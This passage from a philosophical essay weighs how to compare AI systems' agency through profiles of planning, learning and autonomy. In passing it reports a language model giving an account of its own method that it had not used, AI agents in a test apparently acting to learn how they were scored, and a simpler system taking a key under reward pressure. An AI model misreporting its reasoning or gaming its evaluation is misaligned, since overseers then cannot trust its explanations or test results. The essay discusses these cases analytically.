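Dung follows Butlin in counting only planning that rests on learning, because he thinks planning adds to agency only if it is flexible. A chess engine that looks 20 moves ahead but hasn't learned to play therefore gets no credit for planning, while AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, does. But learning already counts towards autonomy, so it would be clearer to give both engines credit for planning and only AlphaZero credit for having learned.

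The language model's reasons are hard to assess because it can give a reason that didn't influence its choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described a method of addition it hadn't used. Researchers could test a stated reason as they might test a judgement of a drug trial, by changing the fact mentioned in the reason and seeing whether the choice changes.

On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The language-model agent therefore has more agency than the genetic algorithm. If we credit the chess engine with planning, it may score higher than the language model on that dimension and lower on others, so neither would have more agency overall. Chai and Railton use a similar profile of seven capacities, including learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. They are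 willing to call even a robot vacuum cleaner an agent, as long as we remember how limited its profile is.

A profile makes some disagreements easier to resolve. Dung requires only minimal goal-directedness for agency, so he counts the traditional chess engine as an agent, but Butlin requires learned sensitivity to later effects, so he doesn't. They can agree about everything the engine does and differ only about whether to call it an agent.

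The profile leaves out other disagreements. It has no dimension for whether a system sustains itself, which Barandiaran and colleagues require of an agent, or for whether people hold it to account. Timaite and Castelle reject talk of more or less agency. They could accept that one system plans further ahead than another, but they would deny that this gives it more agency.

Popa's question about who set the goal isn't in the profile either. Autonomy comes closest, because Dung thinks a highly autonomous system can develop goals its designer didn't intend. A human-set score could therefore limit a system's autonomy without preventing it from pursuing goals or planning.

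In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that some AI agents in a test seemed to act mainly to learn how the test scored them. If so, this is good evidence of minimal agency, because a single goal helps to explain many separate actions. It doesn't show that the agents grasped a reason for wanting this information. Training that rewards high scores could produce the behaviour without any such grasp, just as it led the simpler system to take the key. The report also gives no reason to hold the agents morally responsible. The people who trained and tested them still have to answer for any harm, though how much they are to blame depends on what they could have foreseen.
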